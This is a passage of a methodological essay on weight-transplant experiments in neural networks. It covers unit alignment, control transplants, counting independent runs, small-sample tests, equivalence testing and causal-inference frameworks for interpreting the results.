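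In general, if P is the matrix that reorders the units of a layer, then

W1′ = P·W1 and W2′ = W2·Pᵀ

leave the function unchanged, with any offsets reordered in the same way. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the number of equivalent orders at about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a network with three layers of 512 units. Separate runs have no reason to choose the same one. As Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, explain, common ways of drawing random weights favour no order, and gradient descent treats all units in a layer alike.

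The same problem affects mixtures of two networks' weights, but not transplants of a whole network, in which every layer keeps its neighbours.

### Aligning the donor

The experimenter can reorder the donor's units before the transplant. In activation matching, the experimenter runs both networks on the same inputs and looks for the order that makes their units respond most alike. For inputs 1, 2 and −1, A's units give (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while B's give (0, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0). Multiplying the responses of paired units and adding the products gives 0 in the original order and 6 after swapping B's units, so the swapped order is the better match. For larger layers, a standard algorithm finds the best order without trying them all.

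Ainsworth and colleagues also developed weight matching, which compares the weights directly and needs no data. The best match is harder to find exactly, because reordering one layer changes the best order for the next. Their approximate method improves one layer at a time and takes seconds to a few minutes. After aligning two separately trained ResNet image classifiers, they found no loss barrier on the straight path between them, which suggests that the networks' units matched well.

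Early checkpoints raise a further difficulty because their units may not yet have recognisable functions. In *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of networks, found the ordering of units that aligned the finished networks, and applied it to their untrained starting weights. In fully connected networks, averaging the two aligned sets of starting weights produced a network that classified images well above chance without any training. This did not work for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. An ordering taken from finished networks brings information from the end of training into a test of early weights, so the control donors should be aligned in the same way.

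Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, found that reordering alone often left barriers between transformers. Their method also rotates the residual stream, the running list of values that every layer uses and adds to, and matches attention heads by products of their weight matrices. With these steps, they found paths with little or no barrier between separately trained GPT-2 language models, and between image transformers.

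A transformation that preserves a network's function can still change its later training. Reordering units leaves training unchanged if the experimenter also reorders the optimiser state. Rotation leaves it unchanged under plain gradient descent, but not under Adam, which adjusts the step separately for every weight. Rescaling changes training under either method. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) surveys how such transformations affect optimisation. To measure a transformation's own effect on training, an experimenter can apply it to the recipient without a transplant and continue training.

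Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) showed in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* that poor alignment can spoil a transfer. They pruned one image classifier and applied its pattern of surviving connections to a second one with different starting weights. On CIFAR-10, first reordering the connections to match the second network improved accuracy at every network width they tested, and the improvement grew as fewer connections remained. Even the reordered version trained poorly from the second network's original random weights, but it did better from weights saved some way into training.

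Alignment works best when two runs have learned nearly the same features, but a transplant study deliberately uses runs that behave differently. Reordering units cannot make a transplanted part fit if the recipient has nothing equivalent. A donor of the same type as the recipient may therefore fit better than a donor of the other type, which makes the same-type transplant a weaker control. Measuring the loss after each transplant, before any further training, shows how unequal the fit was.

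One alternative is to build networks whose units have the same function in every run. Bürgin and colleagues analyse designs that fix some weights at the same values across runs, so that each unit can learn certain features more easily than others. This may not be enough if the inputs vary in only a few ways, because units with different fixed weights can then learn the same features about as easily as each other, and their order remains arbitrary.

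The parts can also be joined with a small trained layer, a method called stitching. According to *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)* (2026), Bansal and colleagues joined networks trained by very different methods this way in 2021 and lost only 2–5% in accuracy. The joining layer adds new weights that can learn part of the task, so the self-transplant needs a joining layer too.

### Layers that trained together

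Even correctly ordered layers may depend on details of their neighbours. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) separated this dependence from differences in content. They divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into halves A and B and trained an eight-layer classifier on each. They then copied the first n layers of a trained network into a new one, gave the remaining layers random starting weights, and trained the new network on half B.

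The copied layers came from the network trained on A in the transfer networks, and from the network trained on B in the controls, which Yosinski and colleagues named "selffer" networks. One version of each froze the copied layers, and another let all layers train.

When the copied layers were frozen, the controls performed as well as the original network if only the first one or two layers were copied. Performance fell when copying stopped at layer 3, 4, 5 or 6, and it fell most at layers 4 and 5. The copied layers were already suited to the task, so a mismatch with the task can't explain the drop. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that neighbouring layers had adapted to each other in ways that the new upper layers could not relearn alone.

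The control splits the total loss of accuracy in the transfer networks into two parts:

original − transfer = (original − self-transplant) + (self-transplant − transfer).

The first part is the drop in performance from separating layers, and the second is the drop from using layers trained on other classes. Separation accounted for most of the drop at layers 3 to 5, and the other classes accounted for most of it at layers 6 and 7. An experimenter with only the transfer networks would have attributed the drop at all these layers to the donor's content.

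The drop disappeared in the controls when all layers could train. Transfer networks trained this way beat the original by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Both they and the controls had received twice as many updates as the original, but the transfer networks still beat the controls by 1.4 points, so longer training explains little of the gain. Each network took 9.5 days to train, so there were few runs for any one layer.

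Experiments on starting weights normally let every layer train, which should make lasting damage less likely. But a poor fit early in training could still lead the network to a different solution, even if it recovers the same accuracy. The partial self-transplant is therefore still necessary, and its effect should be measured on the same outcome the experiment uses.

Without further training after the transplant, the mismatch between the transplanted block and the recipient remains in full. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* replaced single blocks in language models and measured how well the models' internal activity predicted brain recordings. Only 2 of 360 comparisons differed reliably from the unaltered recipient, and in opposite directions. According to the paper, this cannot show that single blocks carry nothing, because each transplanted block had to work with the recipient's coordinates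 and normalisation statistics rather than those it was trained with.

### Counting independent cases

In the effect formula, n is the number of independent pairs, which can be far smaller than the number of runs. In *From Acting to Learning*, Yan, Jie and colleagues (2026) trained 288 copies of a language model on different selections of recorded experience. For each selection rule, they combined eight sets of starting weights for the small trainable addition to the model with two sampling seeds. The 16 combinations contained only eight independent starts, so they averaged the results from the two seeds within each set and counted eight cases. They also used hashes to confirm that the runs they compared had the same starting weights.

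Counting repeats as new cases makes chance results look convincing. Suppose five pairs all agree, and the experimenter runs each one four times with the same outcome. Counting the runs as 20 independent agreements gives p = 0.000002, while counting the five pairs gives p = 0.06.

Using a run in more than one pair causes the same problem less visibly. Twenty runs can form 190 pairs, but at most ten if each run is used only once. If one unusual donor appears in nine pairs, all nine may show the same result because of that donor.

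Runs that share a seed may also not be independent. In the weight-decay study, Truong trained two runs from each seed, with different weight decay but the same starting weights and batches, and counted them as one case. Truong also continued training from each checkpoint three times on new batches. The seed for each continuation depended on both the checkpoint's identity and the repeat number, because if every checkpoint had used the same three seeds, a lucky sequence of batches would have affected all of them.

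These continuations measure the noise floor, the difference to expect when nothing relevant has changed. Truong first ran one branch twice with identical seeds at three checkpoints and required the weights, optimiser state and raw outputs to match to the last bit. Truong checked for an exact match because two diverging networks can round to the same accuracy. The continuations on new batches then showed that chance caused much less variation than the differences between checkpoints did. A reproducibility score that compares the two sources of variation was 0.93 after 500 updates and fell later as noise accumulated.

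The noise floor is essential when the measure can't be negative. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend comparing the branches' predictions on a fixed set of inputs, for example by counting disagreements. Any two branches that have diverged will disagree on some inputs, so the average disagreement is above zero even if the transplant has no effect. Subtracting the noise floor, which is the disagreement between two repeats of the control, gives a difference that can be positive or negative.

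### Measures and thresholds

A measure is circular if the transplant affects it directly, regardless of what the network learns afterwards. For example, similarity between embeddings can't test a transplant of the embedding, as noted for Truong's layer swaps. It is safer to measure behaviour, or weights that did not come from the donor.

It can also be circular to choose a donor by its score and then use that score as the transplant's target. If an experimenter picks the best of 100 runs, its score is probably high partly by luck, so even a perfect transplant would tend to score lower. The fair target is the average of several new continuations of the donor from the same checkpoint. This matters for results like Yang and Park's, where the best run's starting weights did no better than others on new data orders.

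The measure also has to be sensitive to changes of the expected size. When Truong took measurements in the weight-decay study, 61% of checkpoints had test accuracy below 1% and 14% were above 99%. Most differences in accuracy would have been close to zero, so Truong compared the logarithm of the test loss instead.

Choices like these should be fixed before the main data are collected. Truong used five pilot seeds to choose the checkpoint selection rule, the measure and the time of measurement, then tested reproducibility on ten new seeds. The analysis of the 15 measurements used all 15 seeds, including the pilot seeds, so Truong labels it as development work. Yan and colleagues fixed three selection rules before testing their trained models on 128 reserved groups of tasks. The best rule still beat random selection by 7.0 percentage points. The models were the same as before, so this tested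 new tasks but not new starting weights.

The choices for a transplant include the main outcome, the number of pairs, the rule for discarding failed runs and the smallest effect that would count. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* adds that the experimenter should look for the donor's trace with the same test that first detected it, unless they register a change in advance.

### What a few pairs can show

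The exact sign test suits small experiments because it uses only the direction of each difference. If the transplant and the control are interchangeable, each pair is equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a coin. The chance that all n pairs agree, in either direction, is

p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ.

| Pairs | p if all agree | p if one disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.219 |
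| 8 | 0.0078 | 0.070 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 0.021 |
| 12 | 0.0005 | 0.0063 |

With four pairs, a two-sided sign test cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the effect. With six pairs it can, but only if all six differ in the same direction. At least nine pairs are needed to allow for one exception. Testing several outcomes raises the number of pairs required. With two outcomes and a threshold of 0.025 for each, six pairs are too few even if they all differ in the same direction.

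A sign-flip test uses the sizes of the differences as well as their signs. It reverses the signs in every possible combination and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. For eight differences of 5, 4, 6, 3, 7, 5, 4 and −0.2, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.070. Only 4 of the 256 combinations have an average that far from zero, so the sign-flip test gives 0.016. When all the differences have the same sign, the two tests give the same p-value.

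Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend at least five seeds for small and medium experiments and three for expensive ones, with a bootstrap interval for the average difference. A bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the observed differences, allowing repeats, and records how much their average varies. This can be misleading with so few seeds. If three differences all have the same sign, the average of every new sample has that sign too, and the interval excludes zero. When there is no real effect, three differences share a sign by chance a quarter of the time, so the interval would exclude zero far more often than the nominal 5%.

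### Showing that a transplant has no effect

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that a transplant did nothing, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a large effect. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend an equivalence test for claims of no effect. The experimenter first chooses a margin ε, the largest effect that would be too small to matter. Two one-sided tests check whether the data rule out an effect above ε and an effect below −ε. At the 5% level, both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the average effect lies entirely between −ε and ε.

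Suppose donors and recipients differ by 10 percentage points, and the experimenter sets the margin ε at 1 point. Eight pairs give an average effect of 0.4 points with a standard deviation of 1. The 90% interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.1, so the experiment is inconclusive. With 16 pairs and the same average and standard deviation, the interval is about 0.0 to 0.8, and the experimenter can conclude that any effect is smaller than 1 point. A margin of this kind would make it easier to interpret Liebana and colleagues' finding that transplanted mouse models lost the link between early bias and later strategy.

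A negative result also needs evidence that the experiment could have detected a positive one. In the weight-decay study, Truong added artificial signals of known strength to the 15 measurements and checked which ones the analysis detected. For a transplant, the simplest positive control is a copy of the whole donor, trained on the donor's own data order with its own optimiser state. If that copy does not develop the donor's behaviour, either the software is faulty or the outcome depends on chance during training. In both cases, a failed transplant of one layer is no evidence about that layer.

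## What these experiments show about causes

If a transplant passes every control described so far and the recipient comes to behave like the donor, then the transplanted weights changed the recipient's later behaviour. The experimenter needs separate evidence for each of three stronger claims: that the behaviour requires those weights, that they explain why the two original runs differed, and that they act in the way the experimenter proposed.

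### Two accounts of causation

A barometer reading predicts a storm, but nobody can cause a storm by turning the needle, because air pressure is behind both. Early weights might predict later behaviour in the same way. The interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward set out in 2003, builds on this contrast: X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions that an intervention has to meet. In a transplant, X is the recipient's weights and Y is its later behaviour:

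| Condition | How a transplant could break it |
|---|---|
| The intervention alone fixes the value of X | The experimenter blends the donor's weights with the recipient's, so the recipient's past still affects the result |
| It affects Y only through X | The transplant clears the optimiser state, but the control keeps it |
| Nothing that affects Y by another route determines the intervention | The experimenter transplants only into runs that are already improving |
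| Other causes of Y keep their values | The transplant and the control train on different data orders |

An experiment can break the first condition and still be useful. For example, giving people random amounts of extra income tests the effect of income without removing what they already earn. Strengthening one frequency in a random embedding is similar, because the original random draw still contributes.

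In Woodward's account, every effect is relative to a background. For a transplant, the background includes the data order, the optimiser state and everything else the two branches share.

Statisticians usually work with potential outcomes instead. Each unit, such as a patient, has one outcome that would occur with the treatment and another that would occur without it. The treatment's effect on that unit is the difference between the two. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) describes the "fundamental problem of causal inference", which is that nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit at the same time. Experiments on people therefore compare group averages.

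A saved checkpoint largely removes this problem. The experimenter can copy it, give one copy the donor's weights and leave the other unchanged, and so observe both potential outcomes for the same recipient. If training doesn't repeat exactly, each outcome is an average over repeated runs.

On both Woodward's account and the potential-outcomes account, a successful transplant shows that these weights changed the outcome in this recipient, or others like it, at this moment in training. For Woodward, the weights are a cause of the behaviour in that background. In terms of potential outcomes, the average effect over the sampled pairs is not zero.

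A claim about weights is also more exact than a claim about behaviour. On Woodward's account, the claim that setting X to x would produce y has to hold for every intervention that sets X to x in the given background. Many settings of the weights produce the same early lean to the right. In the mouse model, an experimenter could either strengthen the constant input's link to the right choice or weaken its link to the left choice, and the network would at first behave the same way. If the two changes later led to different strategies, there would be no single answer to what an early lean causes. Similarly, some epidemiologists object to asking whether obesity shortens life, because the answer may depend on how people lose the weight.

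### Necessity, explanation and mechanism

Transplanting B's weights into A tests whether those weights are sufficient for B's behaviour in A's circumstances. Whether they are sufficient always depends on the other conditions present. Imai and colleagues describe a view, which they trace to earlier writers on causation, that a mechanism is a set of components that together always produce the outcome. The transplant supplies a component that A lacked, and A's architecture and data supply the others.

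To find out whether B needed its own weights, the experimenter has to transplant A's weights into B and see whether B loses the behaviour. Truong similarly argues that changing a property within a single run can show that the run needed it, but only moving the property to another run can show that it is portable.

Even if B does lose the behaviour, the result shows only that A's weights could not produce it, and weights from a third run might. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, for instance, some frequencies survived without being strong at the start.

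A real cause may also explain little of the natural difference between two runs. Suppose that doubling some property of the starting weights raises accuracy by 10 points, but ordinary runs differ in that property by only about 5%. If the effect is proportional, that difference changes accuracy by about half a point. If two such runs differ in accuracy by 10 points, almost all of the gap must have another source. Researchers can test this directly by giving one run the value of the property that occurred naturally in the other.

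A transplanted layer can affect the outcome without being the layer through which the original difference acted, so its effect alone doesn't establish the mechanism. Imai and colleagues discuss a similar problem in an experiment that used magnetic pulses to reduce activity in a region at the front of the brain while people decided whether to accept a share of some money. The pulses changed decisions more when the offer was unfair. This shows that fairness and brain activity interact, but not that unfair offers affect decisions by changing activity in that region. The region could be equally active for every offer and still matter more for some of them.

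### Early weights as a mediator

A seed can affect later behaviour through the early weights or by other routes, such as the data still to come. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) shows how to define the contribution of each route. In one of its examples, a drug gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for them may itself affect the disease being treated.

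The natural direct effect is the effect the drug would have if each patient took as much aspirin as they would without the drug. The natural indirect effect is the effect of patients taking as much aspirin as they would with the drug, but without receiving the drug. "Natural" means that each patient's aspirin intake is the amount that patient would have taken, rather than one dose chosen for everybody.

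For two training runs, the treatment is the change from seed A to seed B, and the mediator is the set of weights at a checkpoint. Let Y(i, M_j) be the score of a run that has seed j's weights at the checkpoint and seed i's remaining data order and optimiser state. Then:

- total effect = Y(B, M_B) − Y(A, M_A)
- indirect effect = Y(A, M_B) − Y(A, M_A)
- direct effect = Y(B, M_A) − Y(A, M_A)

The run that scores Y(A, M_B) is simply a transplant of B's weights into A. With invented scores, the comparison looks like this:

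| | A's weights | B's weights |
|---|---|---|
| A's remaining data and optimiser state | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B's remaining data and optimiser state | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The total effect is 0.30, of which 0.20 goes through the weights and 0.10 goes by other routes. If the transplant into A had scored 0.20 instead of 0.40, the indirect effect would be zero in A's conditions but still 0.20 in B's, where the score rises from 0.30 to 0.50. No single figure would describe how much of the difference goes through the weights. The direct and indirect effects still sum to the total if the experimenter combines them correctly, as Imai and colleagues show. Here, the indirect effect in A's conditions (0) plus the direct effect with B's weights (0.50 − 0.20) gives 0.30.

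Effects along two routes can also cancel. If seed B's early weights raise the score by 0.10 and its later data lower it by 0.10, the two seeds give equal scores even though the weights have an effect. Woodward covers this case by distinguishing a total cause from a cause along one route. Experimenters who choose only pairs of runs with different behaviour will miss such cases.

### Why a network can supply the missing comparison

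The indirect effect depends on a combination that nobody can observe in a human subject. To learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment, a doctor has to treat the patient, and can then no longer observe that patient untreated. Pearl notes that the experiment would require testing the same people twice.

Imai and colleagues propose a crossover design that comes close. Each person first receives the treatment or the control, and the experimenter records the mediator. The person then switches to the other condition while the experimenter holds the mediator at the recorded value. The design works only if the first period doesn't affect the second, which is often doubtful when people remember the first.

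Some studies avoid the problem by copying a document instead of a person. Imai and colleagues cite an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers fictitious résumés with names typical of white or African American applicants, so the name could change while the stated qualifications stayed the same. With a neural network, the experimenter can copy the entire learner. The experimenter restores the saved state before each branch, so nothing carries over from one branch to the next, and can run all four combinations in the table.

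This also removes the need to assume that the treatment and the mediator do not interact in any individual. One of the designs that Imai and colleagues analyse requires this assumption when different people go into different groups. It isn't enough for the interactions to average to zero: in one hypothetical population where they do, the method gives an indirect effect of 0 when the true value is 1. With networks, the experimenter can measure the interaction in each pair.

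*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) also calls on anyone who uses a natural direct effect to explain how to carry out the intervention in practice. For neural networks, researchers can do so by copying a file of weights.

Setting the weights to certain values must still have the same effect as reaching those values through training, a condition Imai and colleagues call consistency. A complete self-transplant tests this, because it should reproduce the original run. The experimenter must also decide which route the optimiser state belongs to, since the seed affects it too. If repeated runs differ by chance, each of the four scores must be an average over those runs.

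Evidence for each link in a causal chain does not replace this comparison. Imagine ten pairs of runs and a feature that a network either has or lacks. Changing from seed A to seed B adds the feature in three pairs, removes it in one and makes no difference in six, so on average the seed raises the feature's frequency by 0.2. The feature prevents success in the four pairs where the seed changes it and produces success in the other six, so its average effect on success is also +0.2. But of the four pairs where the seed changes the feature, three lose success and one gains it, so the seed's average effect through the feature is −0.2. Imai (2022), in *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*, uses the same three figures to show that the effect through a chain can be negative even when the average effect of each link is positive.

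### Changing several things at once

A transplant can change the scale of the weights or separate them from their optimiser state, and either change could produce the effect. A drug trial can go wrong in a similar way because taking any pill makes patients expect to recover, so the experimenter has changed their expectations as well as their medication.

One solution is to remove the extra difference from every branch, as Schulz did with the prompt, the optimiser state and the scale of the hidden units.

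Another method is to transfer parts of the training state in different combinations. Xu trained one copy of a small language model on number lists from a teacher that favoured owls, and a matched copy on lists from an ordinary teacher. Xu then transferred the weights, Adam's first moment and its second moment from the owl copy to the other, separately and together, and continued training without any owl-related data. Neither the weights nor the first moment was sufficient alone, but together they reproduced almost all of the later difference between the two copies' weights, leaving about 0.5% of its squared size unexplained.

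Transplanting only the weights would therefore have underestimated the effect of the owl copy's history. In Truong's much longer runs, swapping the optimiser's moments hardly changed the result. The optimiser state probably matters most when the experimenter measures the outcome soon after the transplant.

### Backup causes

Replacing a cause may change nothing if another cause can take over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gene that normally produces a trait and a second gene that produces it only when the first is switched off. Disabling the first gene therefore leaves the trait in place. A geneticist can reveal the first gene's role by keeping the second inactive while switching the first on and off.

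The same method works for layers. Suppose a network succeeds if either layer 2 or layer 4 contains a certain feature. If both contain it, replacing either layer alone has no effect, but replacing both makes the network fail. Truong's layer swaps suggest that several parts of a network can carry information about the same solution. Testing every pair of layers soon takes too many experiments, since 12 layers form 66 pairs, so experimenters need some idea of where a backup might be.

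A network can build a new backup during the training that follows a transplant, a difficulty that the gene example lacks. Something similar happened in Ding and colleagues' networks, which revived frequencies missing from their starting embedding. Measuring both soon after the change and at the end of training helps to distinguish a cause that never mattered from one that training replaced.

Failed interventions support only narrow conclusions. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes attempts to find where language models represent the carried digit in addition. Neither changing a learned set of internal directions nor transferring short stretches of internal activity supported a simple causal account. The paper concludes only that these interventions failed, not that the networks lack information about the carried digit.

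### Effects that hold for one recipient

A cause can have an effect under some conditions and no effect, or the opposite effect, under others. Xu tested the same difference between the owl copy and its match under three kinds of later training, none of which used owl-related data, and measured how strongly the model favoured an owl answer over a reference answer. Averaged over seven seeds, the owl copy's history changed this score by −0.658, +0.008 or +0.658, depending on the later training.

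Xu designed those three kinds of training to produce contrasting results, but the sign of the effect also varied with ordinary data. The effect was positive in 29 of 42 combinations of seed and randomly chosen later training, and negative in the other 13. The claim "the owl data made the model favour owls" would therefore be true of only some of these runs.

The individual effects are still causal despite such a reversal, but the claim has to name the background, and the experimenter should test several recipients and data orders before generalising. A model of the later training can sometimes predict the direction of an effect. Xu calculated how sensitive the final score was to each part of the weights and optimiser state when the owl data ended, given the training to come. Multiplying these sensitivities by the stored difference predicted the sign correctly in all 42 cases. But the method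 needs the later data in advance, so it explains the dependence on background without removing it.

### Combinations that training never produces

A transplant can produce an unusual combination of weights even when each weight is ordinary on its own. In the earlier two-weight example, a network that started at (1, 0.1) finished at about (1.27, 0.79). A network that starts at (0.1, 1) finishes at about (0.79, 1.27). Both output 1. Combining the first weight of the first network with the second weight of the other gives (1.27, 1.27), which outputs 1.61. Neither run passes through that state, so what the combined network does next may reveal little about either of them.

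Philosophers disagree about how realistic an intervention must be to show causation. On one version of the interventionist account, an experimenter may imagine setting a variable to any value. On another, the intervention must be possible in some meaningful sense. An unnatural combination of weights passes even the stricter test, since anyone can create it on a computer. The result is still a causal effect, but it is weaker evidence about what happens in ordinary runs.

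Copying a whole checkpoint avoids the problem for the weights, because training produced that combination. When the question requires a partial transplant, the experimenter can use donors close to the recipient, or make small changes within the range of ordinary runs and check that the effect grows smoothly with the size of the change. As the example shows, checking each weight separately is not enough.

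### The right outcome by the wrong route

A recipient can also reach the predicted behaviour through a process that ordinary networks don't use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested how often this happens when experimenters change a network's internal activity. In one task, a language model read a sentence about a man and had to continue with "he" or "she". The experimenters replaced part of the model's activity to make it treat the subject as a woman, and counted the intervention as a success if the answer changed to "she".

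Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four language models. An intervention could activate these pathways, but they otherwise produced no output on any of the test sentences, so the models behaved normally. Switching the pathways off afterwards showed whether a successful intervention had depended on them.

One common method searches for the internal direction that changes the model's answer most reliably. On the pronoun task, when the added pathways worked through visibly unusual activity in single units, 81% to 100% of this method's successes got more than half of their effect from those pathways. The search had found the easiest way to change the answer, which was not how the model normally produced it.

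Checking whether the altered activity looked normal did not reliably separate wrong-route successes from genuine ones. Liu and Chen scored each check by how often it ranked a wrong-route success as more suspicious than a genuine one, with 0.5 being chance. Two common measures of distance from normal activity scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, which means the wrong-route successes tended to look more normal than the genuine ones.

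Testing the route itself worked better. Liu and Chen restricted every later unit to the range it occupied in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathways pushed single units outside their usual range. When each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity helped in some of these cases, but no method worked in all of them.

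In models without added pathways, the test flagged at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions. This is reassuring about single units but not about unusual combinations of units, because the test detected at most 2.6% of the successes that worked through the wrong route by relying on such combinations.

These experiments changed activity briefly, without further training, so they don't show how often weight transplants give misleading results. The risk is probably greatest when gradient descent searches for the intervention, as in Yang and Park's distillation. Copying recorded weights involves no such search. With either method, the experimenter can inspect the solution the recipient ends up with, as Truong did by comparing frequencies, or block the proposed route and see whether the effect disappears.

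### From a model to what it stands for

Geologists can't move continental plates to test whether friction between them causes earthquakes, but they can do so in a simulation. The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price argued that such models justify causal claims about events beyond human control, provided the model resembles the real situation in the essential respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the resemblance has to be causal, meaning that the same processes must be at work in both. A small model can look like the real system and still omit a process that becomes important at full scale.

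The same objection applies to a network model of a mouse. When Liebana and colleagues started new networks with W1 from trained one-sided runs, the link between early bias and late strategy disappeared. Real mice do show the link, so if they learn as the model does, they probably don't begin training with an imbalance like the one in the transplanted weights. The model's match to the learning curves is only weak evidence that mice learn this way, because other models might match them too. Experiments that change dopamine in real mice and produce the effects the model predicts are stronger evidence, because they test whether the mice and the model respond alike to an intervention.

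Researchers can also use the model to design an experiment on real mice. They could randomly assign mice to receive extra rewards for one side during the first days, then see which grating the mice come to rely on. This would intervene on the early bias, although the extra rewards might also change the mice's motivation or their attention to that side.

Inference from small networks to large ones is safer, because the experimenter can repeat the intervention at several sizes, though the results sometimes differ. On a second task, in which the verb had to match a singular or plural subject, Liu and Chen's search method rarely used the added pathways in GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights. Those pathways dominated between 0.2% and 7% of successes in GPT-2, but between 46% and 76% in two models with about 7 billion weights. Testing only GPT-2 would have made the method seem reliable on that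 task.
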